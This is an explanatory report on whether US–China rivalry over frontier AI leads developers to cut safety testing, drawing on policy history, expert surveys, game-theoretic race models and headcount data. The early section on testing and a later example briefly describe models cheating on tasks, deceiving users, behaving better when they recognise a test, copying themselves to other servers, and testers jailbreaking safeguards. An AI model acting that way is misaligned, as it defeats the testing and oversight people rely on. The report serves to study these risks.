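# US–China competition over frontier AI and the neglect of safety testing

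## What is the worry, and what would have to be true for it to come about?

The United States and China compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and politicians in both countries treat the technology as a matter of national security as well as business. One worry is that this rivalry leads to the neglect of safety testing, the work of finding out what a new AI model can do and how it will behave. Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on AI risks, that race dynamics "create pressure to deploy systems before adequate safety testing". A race here is a competition in which each side gains from being first and so has a reason to give up safety for speed.

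Plenty of people find that sentence obvious. It contains several claims, though, and some of them are much easier to support than others.

### Frontier models and how people test them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier laboratory is a company that trains such models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Engineers train a model on vast amounts of text and other data, then train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks, rather than programming its abilities line by line. As a result, they know only some of what the model can do and have to test it to learn the rest.

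In some tests, testers look for dangerous abilities by trying to get the model to, for example, walk a novice through making a pathogen, break into a computer network, or copy itself onto other machines. A failed attempt proves little, since the model may succeed with better instructions or tools, so good testers spend much of their time trying to draw the ability out.

Alignment tests check whether the model pursues what its developers and users intend. Testers might set it a programming task that it can pass only by cheating, or let it come across a reason to deceive its user, and watch what it does. Alignment testing gets harder as models improve, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than afterwards. In safeguard tests, skilled people attack the defences around the model. They try to persuade it to answer requests it would normally refuse, or to get past the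 filters that screen its answers, and they record how long this takes.

Grey and Segerie separate misuse, where people deliberately use AI to do harm, from misalignment, where the system itself pursues something nobody wanted. A good result on tests for one does not make up for skipping tests for the other, since a perfectly obedient model would also obey a criminal.

The laboratory's own safety team does most of the safety testing. Third-party evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research also test some models, as do government bodies, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Testing can begin on partly trained versions and continue before the company's own staff start to use the model, but much of it happens in the testing window, the time between testers getting access to a model and its release. After release, monitoring and outside researchers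 reveal problems that earlier testing missed. Many laboratories also publish a safety framework, which sets out the risks they test for and what they do when a model crosses a threshold. If testing produces a bad result late in the window, the developer may have to delay the launch to retrain the model or build new safeguards.

### A short history of the rivalry

China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. The most important American countermeasure was to restrict China's access to chips. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised processors, and American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best ones. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences to sell China advanced AI chips and much of the equipment it would need to make its own. Applications to supply Chinese-owned factories producing advanced chips faced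 a "presumption of denial". Officials gave mainly military reasons in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). They said China used such technology to develop weapons and speed up military decisions, and also to commit human rights abuses.

Two years later the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, went much further. In the first item of its *Comprehensive List of the Commission’s 2024 Recommendations* (2024), it urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program", after the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs, dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains. It also called for multiyear contracts for the leading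 AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for the defence secretary to grant a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill a project's orders ahead of others.

The item has no clause on safety or testing, a notable omission because the commissioners addressed safety elsewhere in the same list. They wanted the commercial space industry to innovate quickly "while maintaining safety as a top priority", and called for an inquiry into safety certificates for consumer products and medical devices from China. Cleveland (2024) reported in *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* that the commissioners had approved the report unanimously, and took this as a sign of bipartisan consensus on China. The commission can only advise, and Congress often does not act on its recommendations, so the recommendation and the vote are better evidence of attitudes in Washington than of policy.

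In January 2025 the little-known Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run its trained parameters. Gul (2026) writes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that DeepSeek's breakthrough knocked $1 trillion off the value of American technology shares. In February Axios (2025) described a broad desire in both parties to outcompete China, at a time when neither Congress nor the Trump administration intended to regulate AI much.

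The contest was close in 2026, though observers disagreed about how close. In July Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that Chinese advances were putting more pressure on American rivals. In November Gul contrasted three American champions with dozens of strong Chinese developers, while Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. Chip restrictions had meanwhile tightened. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) describes new American rules to stop Chinese companies using advanced chips in overseas data centres. Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China altogether, despite having US approval. In Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), the company's first chair, Harvey Jones, says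 "national security dynamics" are changing its market.

### Five steps from rivalry to missed flaws

This history is full of national-security framing, which means presenting AI mainly as a matter of state security, so that speed, secrecy and advantage over a rival take priority. Nothing in it shows that anyone tested a model less. To get from rivalry to neglected testing, and from there to danger, five things have to hold:

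1. Leaders of companies and governments believe that they are in a race.
2. Being first brings a large gain.
3. Safety work uses scarce staff, computing power and calendar time.
4. Because of the race, developers or governments cut those resources, or let them grow more slowly than capabilities.
5. Dangerous flaws go unnoticed as a result.

The best evidence that developers believe they are in a race is what they give up to compete. A laboratory that brings a release forward because of a Chinese model is more convincing than a speech, since an American company that wants to avoid regulation has every reason to talk about China whether or not it is worried. Signs that one side is pursuing a different goal would weaken the claim that there is a race. *China is running multiple AI races*, a Brookings article, argues that industry constraints and Beijing's policy focus have Chinese developers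 competing along other lines of progress. Even so, a side that believes it is in a race will hurry, whether or not the other side believes it too.

Martina and Tong (2024), in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*, quote the usual argument for being first, that countries which exploit rapid technological change before others can often shift the global balance. The argument would be stronger if a lead lasted for years or widened because AI sped up AI research, and weaker if rivals could erase it within months at modest cost. DeepSeek's success made leads look short-lived, but it also made people more anxious to keep them. Developers set their pace by the gain they expect, so they may hurry even if the actual gain would be too small to justify it.

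Safety work uses scarce resources, and the worry depends partly on how much. Evidence that it uses a lot would include launches that waited for test results, or safety researchers who asked for computing power and did not get it. Tests take less staff time if developers can automate them, and delay a launch less if they can run alongside other preparations. Some safety work also earns back what it costs, because customers prefer a model that does what they ask.

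Shorter testing windows would show neglect, as would safety budgets that shrank or grew too slowly. Linking that neglect to rivalry would take further evidence, such as a cut made soon after a rival's advance or testimony from the people who made the cut. Theorists have built formal models of races in which competitors choose how much safety to give up. Rivalry could also lead to more testing, because a government that sees AI as a security matter may want to know whether a model could help somebody build a weapon.

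Unnoticed flaws are the hardest part to study because nobody has a list of them. Researchers can take flaws that surfaced after release and ask whether a few more weeks of testing would have exposed them. They can also give some testers a short time with a model and others a long time, and compare what they find. If the extra time reveals little, the model may be sound, or the tests may be too crude to catch anything however long they run, in which case testers would need better methods before more time.

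All five steps have to hold, so the full claim is less likely than any one of them. If each step has an 80 percent chance given that the earlier ones hold, the chance of all five is about 33 percent (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). That is still a high chance if the missed flaw lets a model help people make pathogens. But a low chance would not mean that testing is adequate, because it can also be neglected for reasons unrelated to China.

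### Which race, and which measure of neglect

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would compete for customers, staff and investors even if China had no AI industry, and this commercial competition could by itself shorten testing. Competition between states puts pressure on the same companies, and it also works through governments, which can waive rules, award contracts or insist on secrecy. One way to separate the two is to ask whether a company would have acted the same way without a foreign rival. If OpenAI rushes out a model because Google is about to release one, it would have done so even without competition from China.

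Commercial and geopolitical competition also call for different remedies. A law requiring every US laboratory to test for two months before release would remove much of the commercial reason to skimp on testing, since no domestic competitor could gain by it. The law would not bind laboratories in China, and opponents can object to it on those grounds. In practice the two kinds of competition overlap. When a Chinese company's model took $1 trillion off the value of American shares, the blow was both commercial and geopolitical.

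"Neglect" is ambiguous too. It can mean that a lab does less safety work, or that its safety share, the fraction of staff, money or computing power that goes to safety, falls. A hypothetical lab might grow from 1,000 employees to 4,000 over three years while its safety team grows from 50 to 120. The safety team would have more than doubled, but the safety share of staff would have fallen from 5 percent to 3.

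Whether 120 people are enough depends on how the need for testing changes as models improve. If each new model needs roughly the same tests as the last, 120 may be plenty and the falling share is harmless. If more capable models have more dangerous abilities to check, and each check takes longer, then 120 may be too few, and so may the 200 needed to keep the share at 5 percent. The safety share is therefore a fair guide to a company's priorities but a poor guide to whether anyone has checked the model properly. This limitation matters more where the safety team is small to begin with.

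### How 272 experts rated the danger

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries on 24 AI risks, including "competitive dynamics". It was a Delphi study, in which participants answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's anonymous answers and reasons. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

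Experts rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about, and 68 of them rated competitive dynamics. Each divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Each expert made these ratings twice, once assuming that companies and governments carry on as usual and once assuming that they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

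| Risk | Mean severity (1–5), business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

Competitive dynamics thus shared the top severity score. It was also the only one of the four risks in the table whose figure fell by half or more, from 16.6 to 7 percent. That drop does not establish that races are easy to calm. Saeri and colleagues caution that their design cannot distinguish a risk that experts think is tractable from one that had further to fall, and different experts may have imagined different policies.

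The ratings are weaker evidence for the five-step chain than they look. The definition that the experts saw covers competition by "AI developers or state-like actors", so the scores don't show whether they were thinking of companies or governments. The definition also states that such competition increases the risk of unsafe releases, which is most of the claim in question. Only nine participants worked at a frontier AI company, where people can see how managers divide staff and computing power.

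The panel may also lean towards alarm. Some participants nominated themselves, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. When all the experts, not just the self-declared specialists, could name their three greatest concerns, competitive dynamics did not make the top five.

The written comments are in some ways more informative than the scores. One expert expected AI companies to behave as car and chemical manufacturers had, releasing products that they knew would probably do harm. Another thought developers could quite easily make the race less intense, because they all want to avoid an AI version of Three Mile Island, the 1979 American nuclear accident. This expert suggested that they could set up a jointly owned insurance company and use it to police one another, but added, "I'm less certain about the situation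 at the international level."

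## Do models and experiments show that rivals cut safety?

A company that thinks its product might cause a catastrophe has good reason to be careful whether or not it has competitors. Game theorists have offered several explanations for why a rival might still make it less careful. In some models competitors cut back on safety, while in others they keep their safety budgets but advance capabilities faster than the safety work can keep up.

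### How hostility lowers safety in a one-shot race

The best-known model is Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team's capability c is random, with every value from 0 to μ equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race and cutting safety helps a team little, but when μ is small, a mediocre team can win by being reckless.

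A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if the winner's AI causes a disaster, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0 a team values a rival's safe win as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win no better than a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows its own capability or any other team's, and that all n teams have chosen the same safety level s. One team considers reducing its safety level by a tiny amount d.

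1. Trimming raises its score by d and its chance of winning by d/μ. Each extra win replaces a rival's win, worth s(1 − e), with its own, worth s. That is a gain of se, so the expected benefit is sed/μ.
2. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n. In those cases it has made a disaster more likely by d, so the expected cost is d/n.
3. The team has no reason to change its safety level when benefit and cost are equal, which means se/μ = 1/n.

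Rearranging gives s = μ/(ne), or full safety if the formula comes to more than 1.

With two teams and μ = 1, the formula gives s = 0.5 at e = 1, so the race ends in disaster half the time. At e = 0.5 it gives s = 1, and the race is perfectly safe. The technology is the same in both cases, but the teams dislike each other more when e = 1.

Hostility between states enters the model through e, which measures how bad a team thinks it would be to lose to a rival. A laboratory executive who loses to a domestic competitor loses money and prestige but can carry on, which suggests a modest e. An official who believes that a Chinese victory would mean permanent subjection has an e close to 1. National-security framing could therefore make a race more dangerous just by persuading people that losing is intolerable. In the model, however, hostility reduces safety only once e exceeds μ/n, where n is the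 number of teams, so the threshold falls as more teams join. At e = 0.5, adding a third team lowers safety from 1 to about 0.67.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were also surprised to find that information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous, because teams without it don't know when the race is close. Suppose there are two teams, and both can see that one leads by a gap Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the laggard must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. It will do so if it values that chance of a safe win more than the leader's, which is worth s(1 − e) to it. This is the case whenever s is above Δ/e, so the leader must keep its safety down to Δ/e to stay ahead. With μ = 1, the gap between two random teams averages a third, so making capabilities public lowers average safety from a half to a third at e = 1. At e = 0.5, it raises the chance of disaster from zero to about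 42 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that safety work slows a team down and that the faster team wins, so it is unsurprising that rivals cut safety in their model. The more informative results are how much they cut it and the conditions under which they don't cut it at all.

### Laboratories that outrun their safety research

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three competing labs that each divide their computing power among serving customers, safety research and research on new capabilities. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. More capable AI is more dangerous in the model, but safety knowledge builds up over time and lowers the danger at every later level of capability. Going slower can therefore reduce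 risk even if no lab devotes more computing power to safety research.

Two forces make the labs hurry. Gan calls the first the contest, in which a lab that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. The second is the hazard externality. If one lab's haste causes a catastrophe, all three lose everything, but the hasty lab considers only its own loss.

Gan measures these forces by the cut in cumulative hazard (roughly the sum of the monthly dangers) that a lab requires before it will accept a month of delay. For a racing lab, the required cut is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N = 3 is the number of labs, r = 0.0025 is the monthly discount rate and π = 0.5 is the prize's share of the industry's value. The parameter κ = 0.075 sets how much a head start helps; at that value, a year's lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. The required cut is then 0.083. If one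 rule set the same research share for every lab, no lab could gain on another, and the labs would accept a month of delay that cut the hazard by just 0.0025. A racing lab therefore requires a cut 33 times as large.

In Gan's model, with 5 percent of computing power going to safety, the racing labs take 18 months to get through the takeoff period and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 6 percent. Gan also tried giving safety a higher share of computing power.

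| Share of computing power for safety | Share the racing labs put into capability research | Chance of catastrophe, racing | Chance of catastrophe, common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

A fivefold increase in the safety share helps, but much less than slowing down does, partly because the labs respond to safer conditions by racing harder. Gan found the same response to better safety research. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the labs kept their old speed, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Because the labs speed up, it falls only to 66 percent.

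In the last row of the table, labs put 25 percent of their computing power into safety and 75 percent into research, which leaves none for customers. This doesn't lower their payoff in the model, because Gan left out revenue from customers. A real company with bills to pay would not go that far, so the model probably exaggerates how much of the safety gain the labs would give up.

More important, the 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs to the calculation. Gan took both from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts of AI development, along with the judgment that a strict safety regime would cut the risk to 40 percent. Gan also assumed that computing power doubles every six months, that labs use half of their computing power for research and 5 percent for safety, and that the prize makes up half the industry's value. Gan chose κ so that racing labs would want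 to do exactly that much research. The calculation estimates how much slower labs would go under a common rule if these figures were right. It assumes that labs race, so it cannot be evidence that they do.

The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. If the starting risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, a drop of 21 points rather than 69. If the starting risk is below about 11.8 percent, no value of κ makes the labs race at the assumed speed. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent, as Gan acknowledges, though a figure for a very fast takeoff should be higher than one that also covers slow takeoffs. The common rule is also nearly a ban on capability research, since it allows labs to spend just 0.06 percent of their computing power on it. If the rule could delay arrival by no more than 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would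 still be 47 percent.

In this model, the labs' safety share stays at 5 percent however hard they race, but racing leaves less time for safety research to accumulate. If real races work like this, a lab could truthfully report that it had protected its safety share while its safety research fell further behind its models.

Restraint by one lab helps little. When one of the three labs alone slows to the pace a common rule would set, the other two slow only from 50 to 35 percent research. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the improvement if the rule bound all three. The risk also rises with the number of labs, from 53 percent with two to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four.

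### What changes when rivals can watch each other

In Armstrong's model each team chooses once, and in Gan's each lab picks a research share and sticks to it. Real laboratories watch each other and adjust. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said that they would favour slowing down if everyone else did too. These models cannot represent such a conditional offer because their players cannot respond to each other.

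*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to a full race. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than a racing firm. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible only once either firm's technology is ahead of safety research, and it generally becomes more likely as the gap grows. The firms can race or practise pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety research can keep up.

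Which of these is an equilibrium, a pattern from which neither firm wants to depart alone, depends on how dangerous racing is. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed. Fudenberg and Koh found two cutoffs for the danger:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, even after allowing for disasters. Racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
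- Between that and (1 − g)α, both are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, racing is so dangerous that a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Only pacing survives.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh worked through a case at 0.9, inside the middle range, where both firms would be better off pacing. If the leader expects its rival to race regardless, its payoff is 0.3396 if it slows down until the rival catches up and 0.3448 if it races at once, so it races and gains 1.5 percent.

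In this middle range, whether two firms race or show restraint depends on which they expect, not only on the facts about the technology. This makes the first of the five steps, leaders' belief that they are in a race, more important than it seemed. A politician who announces that China will never slow down may be describing the situation accurately or helping to bring it about.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier because firms that keep in step with it give up less speed. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example lowers the cutoffs to 0.1 and 0.2, so much smaller dangers are enough to restrain both firms. A laboratory that invests in safety research may therefore make future restraint easier as well as its own models safer.

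Secrecy, by contrast, makes pacing harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh added a delay between a firm's internal progress and when its rival can see it. If safety research moves at half of full speed and the delay is six months, a firm that secretly races gains the equivalent of three months of full-speed work before anyone notices. For moderate dangers, the firms can keep pacing only if the delay is short enough. Such delays arise in practice because laboratories use models internally before releasing them.

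In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that cannot restart once they stop, and assume that danger comes only from pushing the technology further. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If firms learn slowly enough that a rival has stopped, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. A firm that stopped would lose ground and face the same danger while its rival, unaware, kept going.

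Trust matters separately from visibility. Suppose each firm suspects that the other is a fanatic that will never stop racing. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in certain disaster, even if both firms are reasonable. When trust is moderate, stopping at once and racing forever are both possible. When trust is high, two reasonable firms might still race forever, but this rapidly becomes less likely as trust grows.

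Better monitoring can make matters worse before it makes them better. If each firm can quickly confirm that the other has stopped, each is tempted to wait for that confirmation instead of stopping at an agreed time, so neither stops. In one numerical example, once monitoring is fast enough to break the agreement, it has to become about four times faster before a firm is willing to stop first. The example assumes an extremely dangerous technology, and its numbers should not be applied to AI.

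Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes races more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh found that it mostly makes them safer. The results are compatible because they concern different kinds of information. In Armstrong's model, teams learn how close the race is just before making a single irrevocable choice, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's, firms learn what a rival is doing while they still have time to respond. Frontier AI developers may have the kind of information that adds danger and lack the kind that tends to reduce it. Everyone can see from benchmark scores how close the released models are, but nobody outside a company can easily see how fast it is moving internally.

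### Paying people to race

All of this describes what calculating competitors would do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested what people do when they play such a race for money. They recruited 471 people online and included 338 of them in their main analysis. Participants played in pairs, as companies competing to develop a technology.

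In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more in each round, 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe opponent and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. After the fifth round, the game had a one-in-five chance of ending each round. The player who had gone furthest when it ended won a prize of 100 units, far more than any single round paid.

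A winner could still lose all their earnings to a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 90 percent group who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 60 percent chance of losing everything.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance, and those predictions failed. They expected people facing a maximum risk of 90 percent to play more safely than people facing 60 percent, but found practically no difference. They also expected people's general appetite for risk, measured with a separate set of gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, and it did not. The 10 percent group, which they added later, did behave differently, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. One figure caption reports less Unsafe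 play in that group, while the tables suggest more.

The findings in the paper's abstract come from exploratory analysis done after these failures. The more robust one is that participants were more likely to choose Unsafe when the other player had just done so. Their odds of choosing it were about 2.3 times as high in a model that held race position and their own last move constant. The association was statistically significant in all four versions of the main analysis that included it, but narrowly missed significance in the type of model the researchers had registered beforehand (p = 0.057).

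The evidence on falling behind is much weaker than the title suggests. In the two fullest versions of the analysis, when both players had just chosen Safe, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than those in front. That effect was barely significant in one version (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimates suggest the opposite, that those in front were more inclined to choose it again. The experiment hasn't established that falling behind drives unsafe development, though that is a reasonable hypothesis to test next.

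More importantly, every participant had a rival. Without a comparison group that developed the technology alone, the experiment can't show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition. Unsafe paid better in every round, so participants may have chosen it even without a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that even the link with the opponent's last move need not be causal, because each move depends on the whole history of the game. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk. In a race between AI developers, much of the harm would fall on other people, which should make recklessness even more tempting.

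The finding about opponents fits the theory of conditional restraint fairly well. People who answer Unsafe with Unsafe also tend to answer Safe with Safe, so a race among them could settle into either pattern depending on how it starts, much as in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model. However, online participants playing for small sums differ greatly from a laboratory's board, and even more from a government.

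### When competition makes a product safer

Competition can increase spending on safety in some industries, as when car makers advertise crash-test results. Economists who study accidents have worked out roughly when this happens. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reviews their results and applies them to frontier AI. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI insurance and so has a stake in the policy conclusions, but the results come from a broad academic literature.

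Whether rivals cut safety depends most on who gets hurt. If accidents harm a product's own customers, and those customers can see how safe it is, they will pay more for a safer one. Where rival products are close substitutes, firms may even spend more on safety than it is worth to society in order to take one another's customers. When products are very different, firms behave more like monopolists and spend too little.

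Several things weaken this pressure even where customers are the victims:

- Customers who cannot judge safety will not pay for it, and care tends to fall as safety becomes harder to see.
- Much safety research is a fixed cost that a firm pays before it sells anything. More competitors mean fewer sales for each, and so a smaller return on the research.
- A good reputation for safety can stand in for information that customers lack, but it disciplines firms less as their number grows.

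Harm to outsiders is different because the people at risk aren't customers. Courts can make a firm pay for such harm, but only up to what it owns. Trout calls firms "judgment-proof" if they could not cover the damage they might do. Once the damage is enough to bankrupt such a firm, a bigger disaster costs it nothing extra. This matters mainly for catastrophes rather than everyday accidents.

This suggests that competition should push frontier AI laboratories to test thoroughly for some flaws and neglect others. A business customer will soon notice if a coding model deletes files or invents facts, and can switch to a competitor. The same customer gains nothing from a test of whether the model could help a stranger make a pathogen. One of Trout's examples of harm to outsiders is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing, before it has any customers, and commits major cybercrimes.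 Competition could therefore raise total spending on testing while leaving the tests that matter most for catastrophic risk underfunded. A growing safety budget is not proof that rivalry does no harm without evidence of which tests it funds.

Customers may also find it harder to judge safety as AI takes on longer tasks. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the cost of automating work is falling much faster than the cost of having people check the results. They expect it to become profitable for firms to deploy systems that nobody has properly verified, because the firm keeps the gains while others bear much of the risk. If they are right, the market discipline that works for crash tests will weaken as AI products become more powerful.

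### What models of firms leave out about states

In both papers, Fudenberg and Koh suggest only in a footnote that their results may apply to US–China competition. Several features of states don't fit the models easily, and they wouldn't all change the results in the same direction.

In these models, a firm loses only its future profits in a disaster. A government would also lose citizens, territory or its hold on power, and bankruptcy would not limit its losses. Fudenberg and Koh note that competitors who took social losses into account would find pacing easier to sustain. By that reasoning, two governments should race less than two companies. But governments probably have a higher e. Few chief executives see a competitor's success as equal to a disaster, whereas statesmen have gone to war to prevent a rival's dominance.

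The models also assume that a disaster harms every competitor equally, and restraint is attractive in them because the harm is shared. That assumption is reasonable for an engineered pandemic or a system that escapes all human control. But a flaw in a Chinese AI model that lets criminals into Chinese banks would mostly harm China, and some people in Washington might see that as an advantage. The case for mutual restraint is therefore stronger for some dangers than for others, and a two-player model with a single kind of disaster cannot represent that difference.

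The race also has more than two players, because laboratories compete within each country. A government could impose the sort of common rule on its own laboratories that Gan's labs lack, but, like a compulsory testing period, it would not bind foreign rivals. Gan's results on the number of competitors suggest that governments that think only of the foreign rival may overlook how much of the danger comes from having three or four companies racing at home.

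States are also harder to watch than companies. A firm must eventually reveal its technology to sell it, while a military programme can stay secret for years. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, this secrecy slows detection and reduces trust, and both effects favour racing. Intelligence agencies partly offset the secrecy. Governments also have tools that no firm has, such as export controls and sabotage, and they can bargain over AI together with trade or Taiwan. Some theorists have modelled international races directly, including Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), who studied how uncertainty about rivals' capabilities affects investment in safety.

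The models of Armstrong, Gan, and Fudenberg and Koh also assume that competitors know how dangerous the technology is and how much winning is worth. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, knowing that the risk is high is what holds competitors back. Real developers and governments depend on testing to learn how high the risk is. If they test too little and treat the absence of bad results as evidence of safety, they will believe the risk is low enough for racing to make sense, when it may be much higher. Neglecting testing would then be a cause of racing as well as a result of it.

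## How small are the safety teams and budgets of frontier laboratories?

Gan had to assume a starting point for his model, in which labs give 5 percent of their computing power to safety, because real figures are scarce. Frontier laboratories publish a lot of safety research but seldom say how many people work on it, and outside estimates for the same company can differ more than tenfold.

### Which companies gave a number

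The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, made the most direct attempt to measure the size of safety teams. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade nine AI developers, the institute asked each company to list its technical safety teams and the approximate number of full-time staff in each, without counting anyone twice.

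Five companies returned the survey. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a headcount. It reported "10+" people working on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. OpenAI listed eight teams and projects, Anthropic named four teams "and more", and Meta named two. The published answers contain nothing from Google DeepMind on this question. xAI did not return the survey, and the institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

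The best-known outside count comes from Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) wrote in March that investment in safety roles looked "like a rounding error" beside the money going into more powerful systems. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, reports that she counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent. It puts OpenAI at about 200 and xAI at two or three, which would leave roughly 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. Olson called her count a rough estimate, and according to the summary, nobody knows which jobs she counted.

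*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives far lower figures. It counts 604 people worldwide who work full time on technical AI safety, including 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. The field was growing quickly, since an earlier projection had put the 2025 total at 484.

| Laboratory | Answer to the institute's survey, July 2026 | Outside estimates of safety staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four teams named, no figure | About 170 together with Google DeepMind, March 2026 (worked out from Mentat) |
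| OpenAI | Eight teams and projects named, no figure | About 200, March 2026 (Mentat); 15, in 2025 (*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*) |
| Google DeepMind | No published answer | 30, in 2025 (*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*); see also Anthropic |
| Meta | Two teams named, no figure | No estimate in either count |
| xAI | Survey not returned | Two or three, March 2026 (Mentat) |

Turning any of these figures into a safety share also requires the size of the company. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which cites the company's registration filing. *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), a critical post on the blog Intelligibberish, discusses OpenAI's plan in March to reach 8,000 employees. That would nearly double its workforce,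 so it must have had a little over 4,000 people then. These totals include salespeople and lawyers, so safety staff make up a larger share of technical employees than of the whole company. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams are part of much bigger corporations, so it is hard to decide which headcount to divide by.

### Fifteen people or two hundred

OpenAI has a little over 4,000 employees, so 15 safety staff would be less than 0.4 percent of the company and 200 would be just under 5 percent. OpenAI's hiring in the months between the two counts can't plausibly explain a thirteenfold difference, so most of it must come from how each person counting defined safety.

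Companies use the word "safety" for at least four kinds of work. Alignment researchers often run experiments unrelated to the next launch. Other staff test new models for dangerous abilities. A third group builds content safeguards and watches for misuse. Information security staff protect the model from theft. The field count included only teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and some of its numbers are estimates based on laboratories' research agendas and publications. It therefore misses people who publish little or who work on safety only part of the week.

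Some jobs are hard to classify under any definition. *Alignment*, the web page of Anthropic's alignment team, covers tests of whether models stay honest and harmless, but also work on the "ideal persona" for Claude, the company's assistant, which is as much product design as safety. *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in July 2026 Anthropic was advertising for analysts to keep Claude from helping anyone build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. These analysts would not appear in a count of alignment researchers, even though their job is to help prevent a catastrophe.

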